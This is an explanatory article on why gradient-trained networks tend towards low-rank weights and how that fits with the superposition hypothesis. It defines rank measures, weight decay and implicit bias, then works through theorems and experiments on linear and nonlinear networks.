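# Low-rank bias and superposition: how networks that favour few directions can hold many features

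## Rank, features and the apparent conflict

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds adjustable constants called biases, and in most designs applies a nonlinear function to every entry. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The lists of numbers passed between layers are the network's activations. Each entry is the output of one neuron, and the number of entries is the layer's width, m. Gradient descent trains the network by adjusting the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss, a measure of error on a set of examples.

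Learning theorists and interpretability researchers describe the result of training differently. Learning theorists have found a *low-rank bias*: among the many weight settings that fit the data, training tends to reach ones that act along only a few independent directions. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute internally, have proposed the *superposition hypothesis*, which says that a layer of width m represents more than m properties of its input. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces that hypothesis from studies of word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words inside a language model) in 2016 and 2018, through a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues, to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues built a toy model to demonstrate it.

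It is not obvious that a network can favour few directions and still represent many features. Much of the difficulty comes from the definitions, because "rank" refers to several different measurements and "feature" has no settled meaning.

### Measuring rank

The input vectors of length one or less fill a ball, which a matrix W maps to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the factors by which W stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank r is the number of nonzero singular values, which is also the number of these directions that affect the output. The part of the input along the other directions has no effect.

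Exact rank describes real weights poorly, because it counts a singular value of 0.0001 the same as one of 100. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024) uses a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, 1) and (1, 0), which has rank 2 for every value of a. At a = 0, both singular values are 1. At a = 10, they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix can be treated as rank 1 for most purposes.

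Two smoother measures avoid this. The *stable rank* divides the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest. The *effective rank* starts by rescaling the singular values so that they sum to one, pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, then treats these shares as probabilities, computes their entropy, and takes the exponential:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the stable rank and the effective rank both equal k. Otherwise both are below the rank. For example, a matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 has rank 4, but its stable rank is 103/100 = 1.03 and its effective rank is about 2.2.

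The gap between stable rank and effective rank can be much larger than the one between 1.03 and 2.2. Suppose one singular value is 100 and a thousand others are 1. The stable rank is then 1.1 and the effective rank about 720. Some of the theorems on low-rank bias concern stable rank. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025), for example, lists one that bounds stable rank by a constant for a class of two-layer networks. Such a bound shows that one or a few directions dominate, but not that the others are absent.

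### Norms, weight decay and implicit bias

A norm measures the size of a matrix. The *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The *nuclear norm* is the sum of the singular values. For the matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1, 1, the Frobenius norm is about 10.1 and the nuclear norm is 13.

The difference matters once training penalises one of them. Suppose we look for a matrix that stays close to this one in squared error, but we also penalise its size. With a penalty on the nuclear norm, the best answer subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value, stopping at zero. Subtracting 1 leaves 9, 0, 0, 0, so the rank drops from 4 to 1. With a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm, the best answer shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, say to 5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, and the rank stays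 at 4. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the nuclear norm as the tightest convex approximation to rank, which is why statisticians have long used it as a stand-in.

*Weight decay* is the penalty that practitioners actually apply. At each training step it shrinks all weights slightly before the usual correction:

new W = (1 − ηλ) W − η × (gradient of the loss)

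Here η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. The decay amounts to a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of each weight matrix. It can lower rank because a network multiplies several matrices together, although by the arithmetic above the penalty on a single matrix should not. This mechanism is part of the theory of low-rank training.

Weight decay is a bias written explicitly into the training procedure. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys biases that arise without being written in. A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in infinitely many ways, and the training algorithm's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is its *implicit bias*. For example, suppose gradient descent starts from (0, 0) and searches for two numbers that satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 2. The gradient always points along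 (1, 1), so the two numbers stay equal and end at (1, 1). This is the shortest vector that solves the equation, even though the loss contains no term for length.

On a *norm-based* account, all implicit bias is roughly a tendency of training to pick the solution that minimises some norm. Low-rank bias is the claim that training keeps the exact or approximate rank small. The two accounts often agree, but not always.

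### Features, interference and superposition

Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of a feature and commit themselves to none. The usual sense, and the one needed here, is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. "The text is in French" might be one, or "the image contains a dog". If there are d features with values f₁, …, f_d and directions w₁, …, w_d, then the activation vector is their weighted sum,

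h = f₁w₁ + … + f_d w_d = Wf,

where W is the matrix with m rows whose columns are the feature directions. That trained networks approximately obey this equation is the *linear representation hypothesis*. It concerns only the step from features to activations. The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the input.

To read feature i back, the simplest method is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ. The result has two parts:

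‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ

The left-hand part is the signal. The sum is *interference*, the false signal from other active features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so some interference is unavoidable once d exceeds m. The amount of harm depends on *sparsity*, meaning that each feature is active on only a small share of inputs. A feature that is zero contributes no interference, even if its direction overlaps heavily with wᵢ.

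Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, turn this into a definition with two clauses. A set of features is in superposition if

- the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other, and
- some decoder, a function from h back to feature values, recovers every feature in the set with R² of at least 1 − ε, for a chosen tolerance ε.

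R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. Superposition requires both overlap and recovery, because information is lost when overlapping features can't be recovered, and features that can be recovered but don't overlap are stored in the ordinary way, with one dimension each.

The overlap clause is easy to satisfy because it accepts any nonzero inner product, and hardly any two directions in a trained network will be exactly perpendicular. The definition therefore depends mostly on whether features are recoverable, and on how many are. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a set of m features or fewer can meet both clauses, so they also count the recoverable features per dimension. In the strong case this count is above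 one, meaning there are more recoverable features than dimensions, which seems to conflict with low rank.

Prieto and colleagues call superposition *linear* when a linear decoder can recover the feature to the required accuracy, and *non-linear* when only a non-linear decoder can. A feature in non-linear superposition will look poorly represented when tested with a linear readout.

### Why a neuron with several meanings proves little

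Interpretability researchers came to superposition while trying to explain why many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several properties that seem unrelated. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older language model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. Superposition would explain polysemanticity because some neurons must serve several features if a layer has more features than neurons.

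Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which two features are stored along the axes of two neurons and then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but only because of the choice of axes. The feature directions are still perpendicular, so they do not interfere, and rotating them back makes each neuron respond to a single feature again.

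Sometimes neurons mix features because the computation uses the mixture. In an example from the LessWrong post, a small network approximates the product xy by computing (x + y)²/4 and subtracting (x − y)²/4. Its individual neurons respond to both x and y, even though the problem has exactly two dimensions and there is enough room for both. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which the random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, and training left them there although every feature could have had its own neuron. A polysemantic neuron is therefore a reason to look for superposition, but establishing superposition requires the feature directions themselves and a working decoder.

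### The tied ReLU autoencoder

In a real network nobody has the list of true features, which makes both clauses hard to check. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a model in which the features come first. They generate d feature values at random. Each value is zero with some fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the d values into m dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, expands them again:

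h = Wf, output = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

The model is an *autoencoder* because it learns to reproduce its own input, and *tied* because the encoder and decoder share one matrix. Training adjusts W and the biases b to make the output match f. The loss weights each feature's squared error by its importance, which the experimenters choose. In one small version, the model has to pass 20 features of steadily decreasing importance through 5 dimensions.

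The diagonal entries of the d × d matrix WᵀW are the squared lengths of the feature directions, so a feature that the model has dropped has a zero there. The off-diagonal entries are the interferences between features. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove small interferences from the output, though it also shrinks the true signal a little.

The table has rank at most m. Without the ReLU, the output can vary only within an m-dimensional slice of the d-dimensional feature space, and Elhage and colleagues found that such a linear model keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the model behaves like the linear one when the features are always active, but keeps more than m of them when they are sparse, meaning rarely active. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

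### The conflict in four premises

With these terms the clash between low-rank bias and superposition takes the form of a short argument.

1. Training favours low-rank weights.
2. Low-rank weights use few directions.
3. Few directions carry few features.
4. Real networks carry many features.

The first three claims together imply that trained networks carry few features, which contradicts the fourth. At least one of the four must be false, or true only in a sense that avoids the contradiction.

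Both theorems and experiments support the claim that training favours low rank. In *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) proved that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) leads to a two-layer network of rank at most two, however wide the network is. The proof assumes that the training examples are nearly perpendicular to each other and that the network uses a leaky ReLU, which scales negative numbers down instead of setting them to zero. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* reports experiments in which deeper networks tend to find solutions with lower effective rank. Balzano and colleagues are broadly sympathetic, but warn that the theory is almost entirely about networks without nonlinear functions, and that the best weights of nonlinear networks are often not low-rank.

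Low-rank weights use few directions by definition when rank means exact rank. The claim is less reliable for the measures that researchers report in practice, such as stable rank. For example, a matrix with a stable rank of 1.1 can have 1,001 active directions.

By contrast, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) assume that large language models represent more features than they have dimensions, and try to derive from this how loss falls as models grow. Many interpretability researchers share this assumption. The evidence for it has to be indirect because the features are unknown.

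The whole argument depends on the premise, usually unstated, that few directions carry few features. Elhage and colleagues reject the intuition that a linear representation can store only as many features as it has dimensions. Roe and Goldstein's follow-up, *alternative models of superposition*, describes one of their results in terms of rank: the toy autoencoder represents five features in a matrix of rank 2.

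### Four quantities under one vocabulary

Part of the apparent conflict comes from confusing four quantities that can differ: the rank of a single weight matrix, the number of dimensions that the activations occupy as the input varies, the rank of the whole map from the network's input to its output, and the number of features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) lists separate literatures on low rank in weight matrices, in features and in Jacobians (the matrices that describe how a network's output responds to small changes in its input). A result about one of these does not automatically apply to another.

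A layer's activations can have a higher rank than its weights because of the nonlinearity. Let a layer take a single number x and send it to three neurons, each with weight 1, with biases 0, −1 and −2. The weight matrix has rank 1. After the ReLU, the inputs 1, 2 and 3 produce the activations (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), which point in three independent directions. Activations can also have a lower rank than the weights, when a full-rank matrix receives inputs that vary along only a few directions. Balzano and colleagues cite a finding that in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the activations are closer to low rank than the weights are. They also show that the *change* in a weight matrix during training is often close to low rank. The trained matrix can still have high rank, since adding a low-rank change to a full-rank starting matrix generally leaves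 it at full rank, or close to it.

A nonlinear function has no singular values, so the definition of rank has to be extended to cover the whole map. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) gives two extensions. The *Jacobian rank* is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly. The *bottleneck rank* is the smallest k for which the map can be split into two stages, with only k numbers passed from the first to the second. The bottleneck rank is always at least as large as the Jacobian rank. A network can have low rank in both senses even if most of its layers have full-rank weights, as long as only a few numbers are passed on at some point in the network.

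Jacot also notes that a map with bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set. The map projects the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same point, then bends the line through all the required outputs. Low rank in this sense therefore does not limit how many inputs a network can tell apart. This alone does not refute the premise about features, because the information is in exact positions along the line rather than in separate directions, and a decoder needs a great many bends to read it.

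The number of features, d, is the hardest of the four to measure and the least tied to the others. The matrix of feature directions is a weight matrix in the toy autoencoder, but in a real network the directions emerge from everything the earlier layers do, and researchers have to estimate them. A theorem about the rank of weight matrices therefore does not apply directly to a real network's W in h = Wf.

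Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, measured several of these numbers together. They trained small networks to recognise combinations of cycles of length three to six in a graph, with 16 dimensions available for four basic features, and estimated each feature's direction by fitting a linear classifier to the activations. All four directions could have been perpendicular, but at the level of single nodes, two of them were nearly parallel (a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value) in 41% to 88% of runs, depending on the type of network. The effective rank of the feature directions fell below the number of features, yet some of these networks still did their task perfectly. The study's weak point is its standard for counting a feature as present. A classifier had to score only 0.60, where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1, which is much looser than the recoverability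 that Prieto and colleagues require.

The two research programmes make different comparisons. Superposition in the strong sense means that d is larger than m, while low-rank bias tends to make r smaller than m. A layer of width 1,000 whose activations occupy 100 dimensions and carry 5,000 features would show both. The two would contradict each other only if r directions could carry at most r features. Low rank would still make the crowding worse, because the 5,000 features would have to share 100 dimensions instead of 1,000.

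Rank does limit features in one exact sense. Shi and colleagues reproduce a result of Scherlis and colleagues, who assign each feature a capacity,

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

which is 1 when its direction is perpendicular to all the others and falls towards 0 as overlap grows. The capacities add up to at most the rank of W. So r dimensions can hold r features with a dimension each, or many more with a fraction each. Five features spread evenly in a plane get two-fifths of a dimension apiece.

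Whether such a fraction is enough depends on the decoder and the data. Shi and colleagues show that for uncorrelated features with equal variance, every linear readout leaves a total squared error of at least d − m times the variance of one feature. By the same argument, the error is at least d − r times that variance if the directions span only r dimensions. The premise that few directions carry few features is close to correct under these conditions, which exclude sparse features read through a ReLU and strongly correlated features.

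## Why gradient training favours low-rank weights

Theorists have traced low-rank bias to several ingredients of ordinary training, mainly small starting weights, weight decay and small batches of examples. Most of this work covers linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between the layers. A linear network with L layers multiplies its input by the matrix W = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁, the product of its layers' weight matrices. A single layer could compute the same function, but gradient descent on the deeper network adjusts the factors, not the product, and this changes which products it reaches.

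### Small starting weights

Suppose first that each layer is a single number w, the same in every layer, so that the network multiplies its input by σ = w^L. Let g be the rate at which the loss falls as σ increases. A small change in one layer's w changes σ by w^(L−1) times as much, because the other L − 1 layers multiply it. Gradient descent therefore increases each w at the rate w^(L−1) g. Each of the L layers passes its growth on to σ with the same factor w^(L−1) again, so σ grows at the rate

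L × w^(L−1) × w^(L−1) g = L σ^(2−2/L) g.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved that the singular values of W follow the same equation when the layers are matrices:

dσᵢ/dt = L σᵢ^(2−2/L) gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the rate at which the loss falls as σᵢ increases while its input and output directions stay fixed. The proof covers gradient flow from balanced starting weights, meaning W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_lW_lᵀ for each pair of neighbouring layers. This is approximately true if all weights start near zero.

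With one layer the exponent is 0, so a singular value's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. With two layers the exponent is 1, so the growth rate is proportional to the size, as with compound interest. With more layers the exponent rises towards 2. In networks with two or more layers, a singular value near zero therefore barely changes at first, and the one with the strongest gradient becomes large long before the others.

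Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had already solved the two-layer case exactly. If the loss is half the squared distance between σ and a target s, then g = s − σ, and a singular value that starts at σ₀ follows the curve

σ(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/σ₀).

Suppose the matrix that best fits the data has singular values 5 and 1, and the learned matrix's two corresponding singular values both start at 0.001. Time here is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size.

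| Time | Value with target 5 | Value with target 1 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.003 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 4.08 | 0.007 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 4.99 | 0.020 | 1.03 |
| 3.5 | 5.00 | 0.52 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 5.00 | 0.99 | 1.57 |

The larger value reaches 99% of its target at time 1.3, when the smaller one is still at 0.014. From then until the smaller value grows, the network is very nearly a rank-1 matrix. A single layer trained on the same targets has no such phase, because both values approach their targets at the same proportional rate. At time 1, they are at 3.16 and 0.63.

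This separation requires a small start. If both values start at 0.5 instead of 0.001, the smaller one has already reached 0.8 when the larger one reaches 99% of its target. More layers increase the separation. Solving the equation for L = 3 from a start of 0.001 shows that the smaller value is still only 0.002 when the larger one reaches 99% of its target.

Saxe and colleagues derived the exact curve by assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights already aligned with the directions in the data. In their simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights still followed the curve closely. So did a nonlinear (tanh) network on the same task, although they expected the tanh result to depend on the task. The curve also requires the two layers to start at similar scales. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact solutions for unequal scales, where the S-shaped curve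 can become a plain exponential approach.

The table also shows that the smaller singular value eventually grows too, so the final matrix has rank 2. Small initial weights therefore produce low rank only if training stops early or the data can be fitted without the smaller singular values.

For the first situation, Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021) proved in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* that, under ordinary gradient descent with finite steps, the effective rank of the product first drops to about one and then climbs in plateaus. They also calculated when each plateau begins and ends. Their example target is a 200 × 200 matrix with three nonzero eigenvalues, 10, 5 and 1. They defined effective rank as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, but with the entropy formula the plateaus are at 1, 1.9 and 2.3. Stopping during the second plateau gives the best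 rank-2 approximation of the target.

Arora and colleagues tested the second situation with *matrix completion*, in which a network is trained on some entries of a matrix and has to fill in the rest. The hidden matrix was 100 × 100 with rank 5, and all layers had width 100, so the architecture did not limit the rank. With few training entries, many matrices fitted them, and networks with three or four layers filled in the missing entries much more accurately than networks with two.

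This experiment also tested a 2017 conjecture by Gunasekar and colleagues that gradient descent on two factors, from a small enough initialisation, finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data. Arora and colleagues compared the trained networks with that matrix. The two agreed when there were many observed entries, but with few entries the networks reached a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) mentions more extreme examples, constructed by Razin and Cohen, in which training sends the nuclear norm to infinity while minimising the rank. A small initialisation therefore favours low rank in linear networks, but the nuclear norm doesn't fully explain why.

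### Weight decay on a product

Weight decay on a single matrix does not favour low rank, but weight decay on the factors of a matrix product can. If two numbers a and b must multiply to σ, the penalty (a² + b²)/2 is smallest when a = b = √σ, where it equals σ. Penalising the squares of the factors therefore amounts to penalising the product itself, not its square.

The same holds for matrices:

minimum of ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) over all W₁, W₂ with W₂W₁ = W is σ₁ + σ₂ + …, the nuclear norm of W.

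The norms on the left are Frobenius norms. The factors reach the minimum when each has a singular value of √σᵢ along each of W's singular directions. No other split does better, because the nuclear norm equals the trace of UᵀW₂W₁V, where the columns of U and V are the singular directions of W. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this trace is at most ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖, which is at most half the sum of their squares.

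With L factors, the smallest possible average of the squared norms is

σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …

The upper bound again comes from splitting each singular value evenly, and the lower bound from an inequality by Horn on the singular values of products. Weight decay on L factors therefore penalises the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values, with p = 2/L. This sum is the p-th power of the *Schatten quasi-norm*, which is called a quasi-norm because, for p below 1, it violates the triangle inequality that a true norm must satisfy. As L grows, p approaches 0 and the sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank.

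For a matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, the three small values make up a growing share of the penalty:

| Layers | Penalty on each σ | Total | Share from the three small values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | σ | 13 | 23% |
| 3 | σ^(2/3) | 7.6 | 39% |
| 10 | σ^(1/5) | 4.6 | 65% |
| limit | 1 if σ > 0 | 4 | 75% |

How much rank this removes depends on the strength of the decay. With two layers, the growth equation for a target s becomes

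dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ − λ).

With weight decay of strength λ on both factors, a singular value with target s settles at s − λ, or at zero if s is smaller than λ. For targets 5 and 1 and λ = 0.2, training ends at 4.8 and 0.8. The rank is still 2 because both targets exceed λ.

With three layers the starting point matters too. The equation is now

dσ/dt = 3σ(σ^(1/3)(s − σ) − λ),

and for a small enough σ the bracket is negative whatever the target. From a start of 0.001 with λ = 0.2, the bracket is about 0.3 for the target 5 and −0.1 for the target 1. The larger value grows and the smaller one dies out. Had the smaller one started near its target, it would have settled at about 0.78. So in a deeper network, a small start combined with weight decay can eliminate a direction that would have survived either of them alone.

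Balzano and colleagues present a theorem about how each layer's singular values change when gradient descent trains a linear network with weight decay. The target has rank r, and each layer starts as a small multiple ε of an orthogonal matrix, so all m of its singular values equal ε. Fitting the target changes at most 2r of them. The other m − 2r stay equal to one another and shrink to roughly ε(1 − ηλ)^t after t steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. Without weight decay they remain close to ε, so the layer keeps full rank.

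Arora and colleagues showed that training from a small start without weight decay doesn't always minimise the same Schatten penalty. They constructed a fitting problem in which training from a very small multiple of the identity matrix ends at a matrix with ones in its first two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. Adding the same amount to both off-diagonal entries of the top-left 2×2 block leaves the fit unchanged, and adding 1 makes the block all ones, which reduces the matrix to rank 1. Training therefore ends at a rank-2 solution even though a rank-1 solution exists with a smaller Schatten quasi-norm for every p below 1. The nuclear norm is 2 for both. So even in linear networks, gradient descent tends towards low rank but doesn't always find the lowest rank available.

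The penalty acts on the product of the layers, which can be much closer to rank one than any single layer. Suppose the product of ten layers has singular values 100 and 1, and each layer contributes equally to both. Each layer then has singular values of about 1.58 and 1, and a stable rank of about 1.4, while the product has a stable rank of 1.0001. In a linear network the product is the whole function, so the bias applies to the function itself, and measuring only the layers would underestimate it.

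A nonlinear function between two matrices breaks the equivalence, because the network no longer depends only on their product. But some matrices in practical networks do multiply each other directly. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald studied those inside transformers in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*. For deep networks, *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* instead derives a low-rank bias from the conditions that hold wherever training with weight decay converges.

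### Small batches and a fading sum

In practice, training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, showed that combining SGD with weight decay limits the rank of the weights. Their argument doesn't depend on assumptions about the data and applies to nonlinear networks, including those with convolutional and attention layers.

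For a single training example, let f be a layer's input vector and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output before the nonlinearity. By the chain rule, the gradient for the layer's weight matrix is the outer product δfᵀ, which has rank 1. The gradient for a batch of B examples is the average of B such matrices, so its rank is at most B.

Many low-rank steps can still add up to a full-rank matrix. Weight decay prevents this by fading out the old steps. Write G_t for the gradient at step t. Applying the update rule n times gives

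W_T = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ W_{T−n} − η [G_{T−1} + (1 − ηλ) G_{T−2} + … + (1 − ηλ)^(n−1) G_{T−n}].

The bracket has rank at most nB. Everything older than n steps, including the random starting weights, is in the term before it, which shrinks roughly as e^(−ηλn). After about ln(2/ε)/(ηλ) steps this term is smaller than a fraction ε of the whole matrix, provided that the size of the matrix has settled down by then. So the trained matrix lies within a relative distance ε of some matrix whose rank is at most

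r = R B ln(2/ε) / (ηλ).

The factor R is the number of times the layer uses its matrix on a single example. It is 1 for an ordinary layer. A convolutional layer applies the same matrix to many patches of an image, and a transformer applies it to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each use contributes its own outer product. DL Fundamentals' *the secret low rank bias of regularized sgd* (2026) spells out this case and gives the rank of one batch gradient as at most the smallest of BR and the matrix's two dimensions. (Galanti and colleagues define λ so that the decay per step is 2ηλ. The formula above uses ηλ.)

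The bound doesn't depend on the layer's width, so it falls below the width once the layer is wide enough. Galanti and colleagues checked this with layers of width 10,000, B = 6, η = 0.1 and a decay of 0.0016 per step. At ε = 0.3 the formula gives about 7,100, which is below 10,000 but not low, and it allows an error of 30%. At ε = 0.1 it gives about 11,200, which any matrix of width 10,000 satisfies automatically. They describe the bound as generally loose.

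For language models, the bound is too large to restrict the rank. Suppose a batch contains a million tokens, so BR = 1,000,000, and take the common values η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The memory is then ln(20)/0.00003, or about 100,000 steps, and the bound is about 100 billion, but a layer of width 10,000 cannot have a rank above 10,000. The slow decay alone makes the bound too large, since even a batch of one token gives 100,000. So does the large batch alone, because the theorem requires ηλ to be below 1, which puts the bound above a million for any batch of a million tokens. A single gradient from such a batch may already have full rank. Most language models also train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can raise the gradient's rank.

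This means the argument gives no reason to expect low-rank weights in language models, not that their weights are high-rank. DL Fundamentals also cautions that the argument doesn't imply every trained layer is low-rank, and that architecture, normalisation and the geometry of the data still matter.

The predictions hold qualitatively in smaller networks. Galanti and colleagues trained image classifiers, mostly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted the singular values in each layer that were above a thousandth of the largest. Smaller batches, larger steps and stronger weight decay all lowered the average count across layers in several architectures, including a small vision transformer. Without weight decay, batch size made little difference.

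The effect of batch size is harder to interpret because every run in the main experiments lasted for 500 passes through the data. Halving the batch size therefore doubled both the number of steps and the number of times that weight decay shrank the starting weights. Small-batch runs may have ended with lower rank partly because decay had removed more of their full-rank starting matrix. We would expect this from the growth equation and the theorem in Balzano and colleagues, even if every gradient used the full dataset.

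Low rank also had a noticeable but marginal effect on these classifiers' test performance, according to the published version of the study, *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025).

### Networks with nonlinear layers

For nonlinear networks, fewer theorems prove that training alone produces low-rank weights, and they rely on stronger assumptions. *SGD and Weight Decay Provably Induce a Low-Rank Bias* cites a result by Timor and colleagues that gradient flow on ReLU networks generally does not minimise rank.

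Frei and colleagues proved that the first-layer weight matrix of a two-layer leaky ReLU network has rank at most two in the limit of long training, if the training examples are nearly perpendicular. The theorem covers networks that sort inputs into two classes and in which only the first layer is trained. Each hidden neuron has a fixed output weight, which makes it count either for the positive class or against it. In the limit, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples, in which the leaky ReLU reduces the contribution of any example that gives the neuron a negative input. Nearly perpendicular examples hardly affect one another, so all neurons that count for the positive class respond positively to exactly the positive examples and end up with the same weight vector. The neurons that count against it share a second vector, so the matrix has at most two distinct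 rows and therefore rank at most two.

The assumption about the data is strong. For typical Gaussian inputs, it requires the number of input dimensions to grow roughly as the square of the number of examples, so a thousand examples would need on the order of a million dimensions.

Frei and colleagues also proved that the trained network separates the two classes with a flat plane, as a linear classifier would, even when the correct labels depend on the input nonlinearly. In one of their examples, the data form four clusters and opposite clusters share a class, so no plane does better than chance. The network still fits its training set perfectly, but it gets half of all new examples wrong. In this setting, low rank comes with a loss in what the network can compute.

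For gradient descent with finite steps, they proved a bound on stable rank instead. If the starting weights are small enough, the stable rank falls below a constant that doesn't depend on the width after one step, and it stays there. They then tested how the size of the starting weights affects stable rank on CIFAR-10, which is far from satisfying the theorem's assumptions. With a common default initialisation, the stable rank of a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons never fell below 74. With starting weights 50 times smaller, it dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only once the network began to overfit. The accuracy was nearly the same, so the network didn't need low-rank weights to do the task.

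Other data can produce similar early clustering. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved for general datasets that two-layer networks with small starting weights learn only a few directions early in training, and that these directions do not depend on the network's width.

The best-known evidence on depth is older and concerns activations. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh and colleagues measured the effective rank of networks' internal representations before and after training, and found that deeper networks usually had lower-rank activations in the layer before the output. This result is empirical, and it combines the effect of training with an effect of depth that exists before training. Multiplying random matrices spreads out the singular values of the product, so deeper networks tend to start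 with lower effective rank. Huh and colleagues looked at weights only briefly, mainly at how their singular values changed during training.

*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to extend the linear theory to nonlinear networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of fully connected layers. The paper's theorem covers a two-layer network with K outputs, a smooth nonlinear function and a fixed second layer. The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the first layer starts as a small multiple of an orthogonal matrix. Under these conditions, training changes the first layer's weights mostly within a 2K-dimensional subspace determined by the starting weights and the first gradient. The theorem bounds how far the weights move outside this subspace at each step. The bound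 is small as long as the gradient has only K large singular values and the corresponding singular vectors keep roughly their original directions.

Smoothness matters because a smooth activation function is almost a straight line near zero. With small starting weights, every hidden neuron works in that region, so the network is almost linear. The first gradient then has rank close to K, because all error signals reach the first layer through K outputs. A ReLU has a kink at zero, so however small the weights are, it switches some neurons off for some examples, which raises the rank of the gradient. Xu and colleagues trained networks with 32 input dimensions and four classes, and found that the middle singular values of the layers hardly changed under three smooth functions but changed noticeably more under ReLU and two of its variants.

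For deeper networks, the evidence is only empirical. In four-layer networks with smooth functions, most of the change in every hidden layer was in the predicted subspace. The same was true with correlated inputs, with a standard classification loss, and with three other optimisers, although the effect was weaker with Adam and Muon (a newer optimiser) than with SGD with momentum.

They also tested whether a network could train without the remaining dimensions. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten classes, they replaced hidden layers of width 784 with layers of width 2K = 20, which cut the trainable parameters from 1.2 million to about 40,000. The small network matched the full one almost exactly when it started from the predicted subspace, but got stuck at a much worse solution when it started from a random subspace of the same size. The match was weaker on CIFAR-10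 when they trained only the final layers of a larger image network. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and doubling the width to 4K closed much of the gap.

These experiments show that low-rank change does not depend on small batches. Xu and colleagues used the whole Fashion MNIST dataset for every step, so the batch bound was far too large to explain the low rank. The small number of outputs limited the rank instead.

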